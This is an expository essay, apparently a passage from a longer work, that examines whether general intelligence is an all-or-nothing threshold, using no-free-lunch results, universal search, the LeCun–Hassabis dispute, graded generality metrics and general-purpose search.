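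Not all knowledge gives one search an advantage over another. If the searcher knows only that the values are not all 0, seven functions remain and every search succeeds on six of them. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint proved in 2004. No search has an advantage if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different order are equally likely. Ruling out 0, 1, 0 while keeping 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0 breaks this condition.

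The theorem rules out an optimiser that is better than its rivals on every conceivable problem, or even on average over all of them with equal weight, but most defenders of a threshold don't have such an optimiser in mind. Nearly all conceivable functions have no more pattern than a list of coin tosses, whereas the world has many regularities. Nearby places tend to have similar temperatures, and a bridge that is slightly stronger than a good one is usually good too. Ruthenis relies on such regularities to argue that compressed descriptions of the world are possible.

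But this defence changes what "general" means. An optimiser that does well because the world has regularities is general relative to a task distribution, which is a set of tasks and the weight given to each. The distribution may be extremely broad, but the optimiser is no longer good at everything in a purely mathematical sense, and a defender of the threshold has to say which tasks count. The theorem also counts only the points a search looks at and leaves out the time spent deciding where to look, which matters most for many real systems.

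### A universal search and what it costs

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a timetable without clashes may take days, for example, while checking one takes minutes. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method that solves every such problem that any program can solve.

The method runs all possible programs, giving short ones more time than long ones. A program p that is l bits long gets a share P(p) = 2^(−l), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Schmidhuber describes the search as a series of phases. In phase i, it runs every program p for up to 2^i × P(p) steps, and it stops as soon as a program produces an answer that passes the check.

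Suppose a program of 20 bits can solve the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. Its share is about one in a million. In phase 30 it may run for 2^30 / 2^20 = 1,024 steps, so it finishes. The shares of all the programs add up to at most 1, so phase 30 takes at most 2^30 steps, or about a billion, and the earlier phases together take about as many again. In general, if a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search takes about 2^l × t steps. The blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* derives the same formula and points out that the search is as fast as the best program apart from the factor of 2^l.

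The factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin's search is the best possible method if judged only by how running time grows with problem size. In practice, the factor usually makes the search too slow to be useful. At a billion steps a second, the 20-bit program takes a second or two to find. If the shortest useful program is 100 bits long and also runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10^33 steps, or roughly 40 million billion years. Stockfish is much longer than 100 bits, which is about 12 letters of ordinary text.

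Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplying factor to 5. His algorithm searches for mathematical proofs that a program is correct and fast, and runs the best program it has found so far. The rest of the running time is an added term, which matters less as problems get larger. But the time needed to search through proofs again grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the added term can be enormous.

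These methods are about as general as a method can be, yet they are useless for almost everything. This counts against the idea that universality separates powerful minds from weak ones. It counts less against the idea that an efficient general method exists and that humans have it, an idea Levin himself takes seriously.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) questions the common assumption that the constant factors in universal search must be huge. He measures the difficulty of finding an answer as the length of a program that produces it plus the logarithm of its running time, so each wasted bit of program length doubles the time. A practical universal search would therefore need a programming language that wasted hardly any bits. Levin suspects that human brains have something like such a language built in. They evolved for jumping about in trees,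 and yet people prove theorems and predict new particles, which suggests "pretty universal methods" that are also quick. He also notes that people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome.

Levin calls this just a feeling and states the underlying question as an open mathematical problem. It concerns standard hard search problems, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match. The question is whether every algorithm for such a problem can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of cases, or whether there is a perfect algorithm that can't be. A perfect algorithm would give some support to the binary notion, since it would leave very little room for improvement, but it would not show that brains use one. Human success may also owe a lot to books and teachers, which supply most of the useful program in advance.

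### The price of breadth

Levin's search also shows the trade-off between generality and efficiency clearly. The shares can depend on more than program length. If experience suggests that a certain 100-bit program is often useful, the search can raise that program's share to one in a million, and finding it then takes about 10^9 steps instead of about 10^33. Schmidhuber designed a solver around a similar idea. It works through a sequence of tasks and reuses solutions to earlier ones where it can.

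However, the shares can't add up to more than 1, so at most a million programs can have one in a million each. Making a search faster for some tasks therefore takes time away from others, unless one program solves many tasks or serves as a part in many solutions, so that a single share covers them all. How much search time generality requires depends on how much the tasks have in common. Driving red cars and driving blue cars have nearly everything in common, so a system that can do one can do the other with almost no extra work. Reversing a scrambling function and composing a sonnet probably have very little in common.

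Some defenders of the binary notion argue that generality helps efficiency. Suppose a system receives the position of every atom in the solar system and has to predict the Earth's path over the next year. A general system could recognise that it can treat the Sun and planets as single points, and so avoid nearly all of the work. Critics answer that this simplified model works only for orbits and could not predict tomorrow's weather. Both points are correct. The specialised model is efficient, and the system is general because it can choose a suitable model for each question. Choosing also takes time, and a system that only predicted orbits could skip that step.

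A network trained for one goal can answer in a single pass, without searching through options each time, because it has already learned good responses. It may also ignore everything in its environment that is irrelevant to that goal. If someone then gives it a different goal, the learned responses may be worthless, whereas a system that plans from a model of its environment can plan for the new goal straight away. Current machine learning often relies on learned responses because they take less computation than planning each time, and most systems face the same few goals repeatedly.

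### When simpler problems get more weight

The no-free-lunch theorem gives every function equal weight, which is unrealistic. An obvious fix is to assume that an unknown computer program generated the problem, and to give simple problems more weight than complicated ones. Everitt and colleagues asked whether one general method could then be better than the rest. They gave each function a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This weighting, due to Ray Solomonoff, also appears in some proposals for measuring intelligence.

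They proved that there is a free lunch under this weighting, meaning that once the number of points is large enough, some searches find the best point sooner on average than others. This is because rearranging a function's values can change how simple it is. A function with a single 1 at the first point has a very short description, but if the 1 is at an arbitrary point among a billion, the description also has to include that point's position. The two functions have the same values in a different order but different weights, so the condition for the no-free-lunch theorem fails.

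The advantage is limited. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for any strategy, the average number of looks needed to find the best point grows in proportion to the number of points. Functions with a single 1 among many 0s, which they call needle-in-a-haystack functions, are enough to cause this. With a million points, specifying the needle's position takes about 20 bits, while specifying a typical patternless function takes about a million, so needle functions are simple and get a lot of weight. They are also as hard as a search problem can be, because each 0 rules out only the point where it was found. Any search therefore needs about half a million looks on average.

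Another of their proofs shows that every optimiser a computer could run does its worst on some simple function. A short program can simulate the optimiser on every possible function and print the one with the worst result. Because the program is short, that function is simple and gets a weight that doesn't shrink as the number of points grows.

These results are easy to overstate. The guaranteed growth may be extremely slow, since the constant of proportionality is around 2^(−100) for an optimiser with a 100-bit description. One search could still be vastly better than another in practice, and Everitt and colleagues warn against being too gloomy. But the results do show that simple problems alone aren't enough to make a general optimiser efficient. The problems also need helpful structure, such as good solutions lying near other good ones.

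The same weighting works much better for prediction. A method that predicts the next item in a sequence from the simplest explanations of the earlier items is optimal in a certain theoretical sense. An optimiser has a harder job because it must choose its own data, and any evaluation it uses to learn about the function is unavailable for testing the most promising point. A system could therefore be a very general predictor without being an equally general optimiser.

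### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. One of his examples was chess, which he said people play worse than machines because they don't have the memory to explore a large tree of moves.

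Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the tasks it learns from, but he considered a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

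A few months later, LeCun set out the position at length with Judah Goldfeder and Philippe Wyder, two of his co-authors on the reply, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but they think this hardly matters. With limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better.

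Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. Hassabis uses the word for what a system could learn if it had no practical limits, which is close to Ruthenis's sense, while LeCun uses it for what a system can learn to do well within those limits. A human brain could be general in the first sense and specialised in the second, and nothing either man said about chess rules this out.

Hassabis's sense of "general" may be too broad to mark the important threshold. He counted current AI models as approximate Turing machines, but Fortune (2026) reported that he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. If both statements are right, human-level AGI requires more than being an approximate Turing machine. LeCun's sense is too strict. If a system has to do well at every possible task to count as general, nothing ever will, and we can't use the word to distinguish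 a person from a thermostat.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and add that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. They point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on one problem. They also note that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each, and that some large models send different inputs to different specialised parts of the network.

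The argument about energy works only if the tasks have little in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure, and the dispute is about how much structure the important tasks share. AlphaFold is good evidence that concentrating on one problem is effective. But it is also a specialised tool that people built, which fits Hassabis's point about inventing chess. A general system doesn't have to beat every specialist itself if it can make specialists when it needs them.

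Goldfeder and colleagues come close to accepting this. They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Many people would call that general intelligence, although Goldfeder and colleagues object to the name. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which makes it a matter of degree. The ranking would depend on how speed is measured. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours of starting to train, faster than any person has, but it played far more games in that time than a person could in a lifetime.

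## How can generality be measured by degrees?

If generality comes in degrees, it should be measurable. The questioner in the 2023 exchange ranked systems by how many domains they handle and how broad those domains are. Researchers have since proposed more careful measures, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which tasks to include and how to weight them.

### Counting domains

The simplest measure is a count of the domains in which a system does well, but the count depends on how someone divides tasks into domains. Chess can be one domain or three (openings, middlegames and endgames). Anyone who divides board games finely and languages coarsely can make a game-playing system look more general than a translation system.

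Published lists of abilities differ even when they draw on the same theory. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory sorts human mental abilities into groups, using a century of data on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with human minds, takes five domains from this theory and gives a system 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten domains from it, including vision and hearing, but leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch. A system that can't move or feel objects therefore loses marks on the list of five but not on the list of ten.

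Measuring how even the scores are does not solve the problem. José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors give an example in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). Two agents attempt six tasks with four questions each, and both get 15 of the 24 questions right. Agent A gets two or three right in every task. Agent B gets all four right in three tasks, three right in another, and none right in the other two. A's scores vary much less (variance 0.016 against 0.203), so A looks more general.

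But if we sort the same 24 questions into four subjects, we find that A failed every question in one of them. When we also sort them by difficulty, A's failures are spread over all levels, so A looks like someone with a strange gap. B did well on the easy questions and failed the hard ones, like an ordinary student who hasn't reached the advanced material.

Evenness has other defects as a measure of generality. Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns* that an agent that fails everything has perfectly even scores. Variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 have four times the variance of 3, 3, 2 and 3, although the first agent did exactly twice as well as the second on every task. And if every answer is marked either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so it gives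 no information beyond the average.

### Giving simpler environments more weight

Legg and Hutter avoided drawing up a list of domains when they turned their definition of intelligence into a formula. The formula, which they published in 2007, covers every environment that a computer program can describe, where an environment is anything an agent can act in and receive a score from, such as a game or a maze. They needed unequal weights, since the no-free-lunch theorem makes all methods tie when every conceivable problem counts equally. Their measure of an agent π is

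Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V is the agent's expected score in an environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Everitt and colleagues used a similar weighting for search problems.

Suppose there are only three environments, with K equal to 2, 5 and 10. A specialist scores 1 in the second and 0 in the others, so its total is 2^(−5), or about 0.03. A generalist scores 0.5 in all three, so its total is 0.5 × (2^(−2) + 2^(−5) + 2^(−10)), or about 0.14, which is higher than the specialist's, as one would hope.

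However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language where the specialist's environment takes 1 bit to describe and each of the others takes 12, the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.25, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

A language that does this is easy to build from the original one by letting the single bit 1 stand for the specialist's environment and putting a 0 in front of every other program. The other two environments now take 3 and 11 bits, only one more each than before, and the specialist already wins by 0.5 to about 0.31. In this example the specialist wins whenever its own environment has more than half of the total weight.

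The choice of language affects which agents rank highest, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that this problem is not confined to small examples. The usual defence of such weightings is that any general programming language can imitate any other by using a translation program. If the translator is c bits long, descriptions grow by at most c bits and weights shrink by at most a factor of 2^c, which would be 2^1000 for a translator of 1,000 bits. This limit is reassuring in prediction, where a fixed factor matters less as data accumulate, but much less reassuring here, because the score is a sum and no later data can correct a bad choice of weights.

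The measure has two further problems. No program can work out K for every environment, so anyone using the measure has to approximate it. The total also mixes how well an agent performs with the range of environments where it performs well. With the original weights, an agent that scored 0.56 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two would get a total of 0.14, the same as the generalist.

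### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo and co-authors dealt with this mixing by plotting an agent's success against the difficulty of the tasks. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Difficulty can come from the task itself, such as the number of things to remember, or from how often other agents fail it. The agent's capability is the area under the curve:

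Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on where that area lies. An agent is general, on this definition, if it solves more or less everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. To measure this, the method first calculates

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The "spread" S and the generality Γ are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The table also includes an agent that solves only the tasks harder than 5.

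| Tasks solved | Capability | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only those above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column rescales generality to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. (The printed formula for this takes the square root of a negative number when an agent is more general than that, so it only works if one sets the sign aside before taking the root.)

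This approach is attractive because nobody has to name the domains. An agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones probably relies on methods that suit only some kinds of task, and its failures show up in the curve whatever those kinds are. A perfectly general agent is also predictable, because if it solves one task, it solves every easier one. If two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

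Capability can grow without any loss of generality. In *I.G*, an earlier set of working notes, Hernández-Orallo (2018) moved a steep curve about four units towards the harder tasks. Capability rose from 10.50 to 14.51, while generality stayed at 3.98.

An agent can therefore be perfectly general and very weak. A program that solved all the trivial tasks and nothing else would have infinite generality. Many people would hesitate to call it a general intelligence, but the result is useful because it lets us describe a broad but shallow system without implying that it is strong.

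### People, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and co-authors applied the method to a varied collection of old and new test results. The table gives some of the averages for normalised generality, and the correlation between generality and capability within each group.

| Test | Who took it | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
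| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Atari games | AI systems, with a human for reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |

These averages cannot be used to rank the species, because the tests differ in their tasks and in how they define difficulty. People appear in both the maze group, with a mean of 0.31, and the primate group, with a mean of 0.91. Comparisons within a single test are more informative.

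The letter-series task was to continue or complete a sequence of letters. The researchers rated the difficulty of each sequence with Levin's measure, which combines program length and running time. The 48 people had a mean generality of 0.45. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult sequences that used such steps but failed simple ones that followed another pattern. MagicHaskeller, a program not designed for letter series, was near the middle of the human range in both capability and generality.

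In the object recognition test, people, macaques and six neural networks were shown a distorted picture for a tenth of a second, then had to choose which of two objects it had been. People were the most general and the most capable. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5, but none of the networks did so consistently. Hernández-Orallo and co-authors acknowledge that the very high correlation between generality and capability may have arisen because the test's pictures covered only a small range of difficulty.

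In one test, rats had to tell a new odour from those they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours to remember. Most rats' success rates changed little as the number of odours grew, so that number was a poor guide to whether a rat would succeed. Researchers often assume instead that a rat does this perfectly until its memory is full. In a simple test of learning from rewards, a group of basic learning programs was more general than a group of people with similar capability.

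The correlations bear on an old worry that strong minds tend to be specialised. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, noticed early in the 20th century that people who do well in one mental test usually do well in others. He also found that this link was weaker among abler people, with an average correlation between tests of 0.47 in a normal group and 0.78 in a group of low ability. Hernández-Orallo looked for a similar pattern in the programs entered for a 2015 video game competition and in very simple artificial agents, and didn't find it. The 2021 results mostly agree with his. Apart from object recognition, more capable agents were at most slightly more general and rarely much less general.

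The method doesn't require dividing tasks into domains, but its results still depend on which tasks are chosen. Hernández-Orallo and co-authors also analysed two World Computer Chess Championships, using an opponent's final score as the difficulty of beating it. The programs had mean generalities of 0.41 and 0.73, although every task was a game of chess. "General" here means consistent across the tasks in the test, so a chess program can score as highly as any other system if the test contains only chess games.

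Measuring generality by degrees also requires a scale of difficulty, and the result depends on how difficulty is defined. When the researchers analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, one definition gave a mean generality of 0.75 and a correlation between generality and capability of −0.32. Another definition, applied to the same programs and flowers, gave a mean of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.11.

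Rescaling difficulty can change which agent counts as more general, even if the tasks stay in the same order. For example, one agent might solve everything up to difficulty 8 and half of the tasks between 8 and 10, while another solves half of the tasks up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder. Their spreads are 1 and 1.5, so the stronger agent is more general. If every difficulty is squared, the ranges where they solve half of the tasks become 64 to 100 and 0 to 9. The spreads become 18 and 4.5, so the weaker agent is now more general. The ranking by normalised score also reverses. The original scale is as arbitrary as the squared one unless there is some reason to think that a task of difficulty 10 is twice as hard as a task of difficulty 5. Hernández-Orallo notes that such changes affect capability and recommends scales whose units can sensibly be added.

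Some scores stay the same under any such rescaling of difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to a certain difficulty still does so after the difficulties are squared, and a flat curve stays flat. The scores of 1, 0 and −1 are therefore more reliable than the scores between them, which is a weakness in a measure meant to capture degrees.

### Profiles of scores

Hendrycks and colleagues went back to a list of domains but published the score for each. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as an educated adult. Each of their ten domains is worth 10% of the total score, and an AI needs 100% to qualify. The tests resemble those that psychologists give to people, and a person has to judge many of the answers. The table shows the scores for two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

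| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

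These are still the latest scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' website, which listed only the two models in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also uses model scores from the 2025 table. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of current AI.

The profile of scores is much more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from mathematics, hearing and reasoning about new problems. Neither model could store long-term memories, because each conversation started from the same fixed network. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile.

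They also warn that a strength in one domain can hide a weakness in another. A model that can't form lasting memories can keep a lot of text in its input instead, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them inefficient and brittle. This seems a little harsh, since people also use notebooks and libraries, and Ruthenis counts on pen and paper to make human intelligence fully general. But a model that rereads all its notes every time will struggle with a job that takes weeks, so a test short enough for the workaround to succeed could miss the weakness.

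Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the equal weights have no deep justification. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* leaves out vision and hearing because it reduces the domains to two broad human abilities, and vision and hearing fit neither of them. Dropping them and averaging the other eight domains would raise GPT-4 from 27% to about 34% and GPT-5 from 57% to about 59%. GPT-5 would still score higher, but the gap between the models would shrink by a sixth.

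*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because a very high score in one domain can make up for a score of zero in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Any zero makes the result zero, so high scores could not make up for a missing ability. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0%, despite GPT-5's large gains.

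The domains come from tests of people. A machine may have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in humans, and it may have abilities that no human test measures. A human profile is a sensible way to measure how far an AI is from doing what people can do, but it is less suitable for measuring how general an optimiser is in Legg and Hutter's wider sense.

### Generality as learning many tasks

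Some researchers would drop the idea of intelligence and keep only generality. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn from a distribution Q:

E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. The Legg–Hutter measure has essentially this form, with simpler environments more likely to be drawn. So does the average used by Hendrycks and colleagues, with ten equally likely domains. Dhar and colleagues leave Q open so that it can reflect what people use models for and change when their needs change.

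They illustrate this with three engineers who each design a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes that handball and badminton are the important tasks, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The second looks for a hidden quality of "athletic intelligence", which can't capture the conflicting demands of the three sports. The third aims for good performance across all three and succeeds, but this engineer's list of tasks included polo from the start. The story shows the value of having the right list, but doesn't help anyone prepare a robot for a sport that nobody has mentioned.

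Dhar and colleagues draw theoretical support from multitask learning, in which one system learns several tasks together and can reuse what they have in common. They argue that when a system is tested on n tasks, with m examples of each, the error in its estimated score shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). With m fixed, 100 tasks would give an estimate ten times as precise as a single task.

Testing on more tasks helps, but the formula understates the error from testing on only a few. It counts three games with a million positions each as equal to 3,000 games with a thousand each, since both total three million positions. Three games give little idea of how a system would do at the rest, however many positions are tested. An earlier step in the same proof includes a separate error that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, and the final result should include it too.

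Dhar and colleagues also say that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average can fail on very different tasks. They therefore use the curve of success against difficulty. They credit their formula for spread to the 2021 paper, but that paper's formula is different. Theirs measures how far the tasks an agent solves lie from the average difficulty of those tasks. With difficulties from 0 to 10, an agent that solves every task gets a spread of about 9.1, and one that solves half of the tasks at each level gets about 6.5. A larger spread means less generality, so the agent that never fails counts as less general. The 2021 formula correctly gives that agent a spread of 0.

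### Could a graded measure reveal a threshold?

Generality could have a threshold even if it is measured by degrees. The scores of different systems might cluster at the two extremes, or a single system's score might jump during training. Either result would favour the all-or-nothing view, provided that the jump reflected a change in the system and not the scoring method.

The scoring method can easily produce a sudden jump in measured generality when the system has hardly changed. Suppose a system has full marks in nine of the ten domains, and its score in the tenth, memory storage, rises from 0 to 1%. Its ordinary average rises from 90% to 90.1%, but its geometric mean jumps from 0 to about 63%. Changing the difficulty scale can also make a steady rise look sudden, by stretching one part of it.

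The score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0% for GPT-4 to 7% for GPT-5, out of a possible 10%. A defender of the threshold might cite this rise, because such reasoning is close to what Ruthenis thinks a general system must be able to do. The two models were released two years apart, so their scores can't show whether the rise was sudden. That would take scores for a series of models in between, and ideally for many stages in the training of one model.

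Longer series exist for overall capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. It puts Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, at about 144, Gemini 3 Flash at 151 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, at 155. The estimate for Gemini 3 Flash ranges from roughly 146 to 158 and overlaps the ranges for the other two models, so a jump of a few points would be hard to detect. A model could also raise its score by getting better at things it could already do, because the index measures how strong a model is across the benchmarks.

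The 2021 results measure generality separately, and they don't show two clear groups. In the maze test, for example, people's scores ranged widely, and about 13% had negative generality because they did worse on the easier mazes. But this variation is among humans, whom defenders of the threshold already consider general, and on one kind of puzzle. It is weak evidence about whether there is a gap between humans and everything else. A better test would use the same broad set of tasks for many different systems and check whether any gap remained under other reasonable weights and difficulty scales.

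Even that test could miss the threshold Ruthenis describes, since a general core might be too weak at first to affect behaviour. Conversely, a definition can set a cutoff that doesn't match any real change in how systems work. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, so by their definition every system either is an AGI or isn't. But a system at 99% could be almost identical to one at 100%, and nothing in their framework implies that the last point changes how the system works.

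## Does generality depend on what a system does or on how it works inside?

All of these measures start from how a system has performed on a set of tasks, which the respondent in the 2023 exchange thought was the wrong basis for judging generality. Suppose two programs have each answered the same thousand addition problems correctly, one by looking up the answers in a stored list and the other by adding the numbers. Their records are identical, but only the program that adds will get a new problem right. On the structural view, that program was already more general before it was given a new problem.

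The respondent cared about the internals because they help predict behaviour. A bolder claim is that the internals would matter even if two systems behaved identically on every task anyone could set.

### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour as well as a person can. Its programmers have written out, in advance, every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block argued that this machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

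The list would be too long to store. Suppose the judge can choose from only a million remarks at each turn, and the machine stores one reply to each. After 14 turns there are (10^6)^14 = 10^84 possible conversations, which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but he only needed it to be possible in principle.

The size of a list of stored replies may not matter to an argument about what the word "intelligent" means, but it matters a great deal to anyone judging a real system. No list can cover every possible hour-long conversation, so a real system that converses well for an hour on any subject must have some shorter way of producing its replies. Broad competence is good evidence about how a system works inside, provided that there are far too many tasks for it to have stored the answers. A perfect score on a published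 test of a thousand questions is much weaker evidence, because the questions and answers fit in a small file.

Block's machine also probably would not count as a general optimiser, because its programmers prepared it for everything that could happen within the hour, and it has no replies to print after that.

Chess offers a practical-scale example of the same choice between storing answers and working them out. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, points out that one program could store a book of the best opening moves, while a much shorter one could find the same moves by looking ahead. The shorter program takes longer to run, so storing answers isn't always a sign of poor design.

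### A search that accepts new problems

If a general system works out its answers, its method has to apply to more than one kind of problem. Some alignment researchers call such a method general-purpose search. It takes a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It does not have to solve every possible problem, which would be hopeless, or work by inventing complete plans and discarding the bad ones.

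Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle is a simple example. A standard method called A* (pronounced "A star") keeps a list of places it has reached. For each place, it adds the distance driven so far to the straight-line distance left to Seattle, and it always continues from the place with the lowest total. With rough distances in miles and a simplified map, its first list looks like this.

| Place | Driven so far | Straight line to Seattle | Total |
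|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 385 | 625 | 1,010 |
| San Francisco | 380 | 680 | 1,060 |
| Phoenix | 370 | 1,115 | 1,485 |

A* continues from Sacramento and reaches Portland after 965 miles. Portland is 145 miles from Seattle in a straight line, so its total is 1,110. San Francisco now has the lowest total, but the route through it reaches Portland after 1,015 miles, so A* keeps the route through Sacramento. From Portland it reaches Seattle after 1,140 miles. Every other total on the list is higher, so it stops without having looked at any roads out of Phoenix.

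Giving the program a new destination, such as Denver, changes only the straight-line distances. This is called retargeting, and it is useful even to a system with one final goal. For example, the best route from Los Angeles to Seattle through Portland contains the best route from Los Angeles to Portland, so the search can call itself with Portland as the target. Some researchers expect training to favour retargetable search because a system that breaks problems into parts has to aim its search at many intermediate targets, and one reusable procedure takes up less of a network than a separate procedure for each.

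General-purpose search would be too slow without heuristics, but a heuristic that suits one task can be useless for another. Straight-line distance helps with planning a route but not with moderating an online argument. The usual answer is that a general system can make its own heuristics. One way is to drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use the solution as a guide. Straight-line distance, for example, comes from ignoring the constraint that cars must stay on roads. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket might first consider only their calendar, which leaves two or three free slots, then choose the shop nearest to where they will be, and only then think about the frozen food. Heuristics of this sort depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a busy person can also start with their calendar when planning a holiday or a meeting.

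Deep Blue's knowledge was much less reusable. Its rule about rooks blocked by pawns is meaningless in Go or on a road map, and it could not come up with a similar rule for another game. But its alpha-beta search would work in many two-player games if someone supplied the rules and an evaluation function. A programmer could also give a classical chess engine a new goal, such as losing all its pieces, by changing how it scores positions.

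Systems differ in the range of goals they can be retargeted to. A chess engine can accept various goals on a chessboard, and A* can accept any two points on any map, while a person can plan a journey or a chess game. This range looks like a matter of degree. Anyone arguing for a threshold would have to show that the range suddenly becomes unlimited at some point, as Ruthenis believes it does in a system with a general core.

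### From heuristics to search

The contrast between storing answers and working them out is also less sharp than the examples suggest. *Searching for Search* measures optimisation in bits, much as Yudkowsky does, and discusses where those bits come from. Examining candidates one by one may supply only a few of them. Chess masters remember positions better than novices because they treat a familiar group of pawns as a single unit, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. These learned units rule out most conceivable arrangements before any search starts.

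Suppose there are about a million candidates (2^20), and experience immediately narrows them down to about a thousand (2^10). Experience has supplied 10 of the 20 bits, and searching the remaining thousand supplies the other 10. Any other split is possible, so there is a spectrum from pure heuristics to pure search. Stockfish is in between, since it searches using a trained network to score positions.

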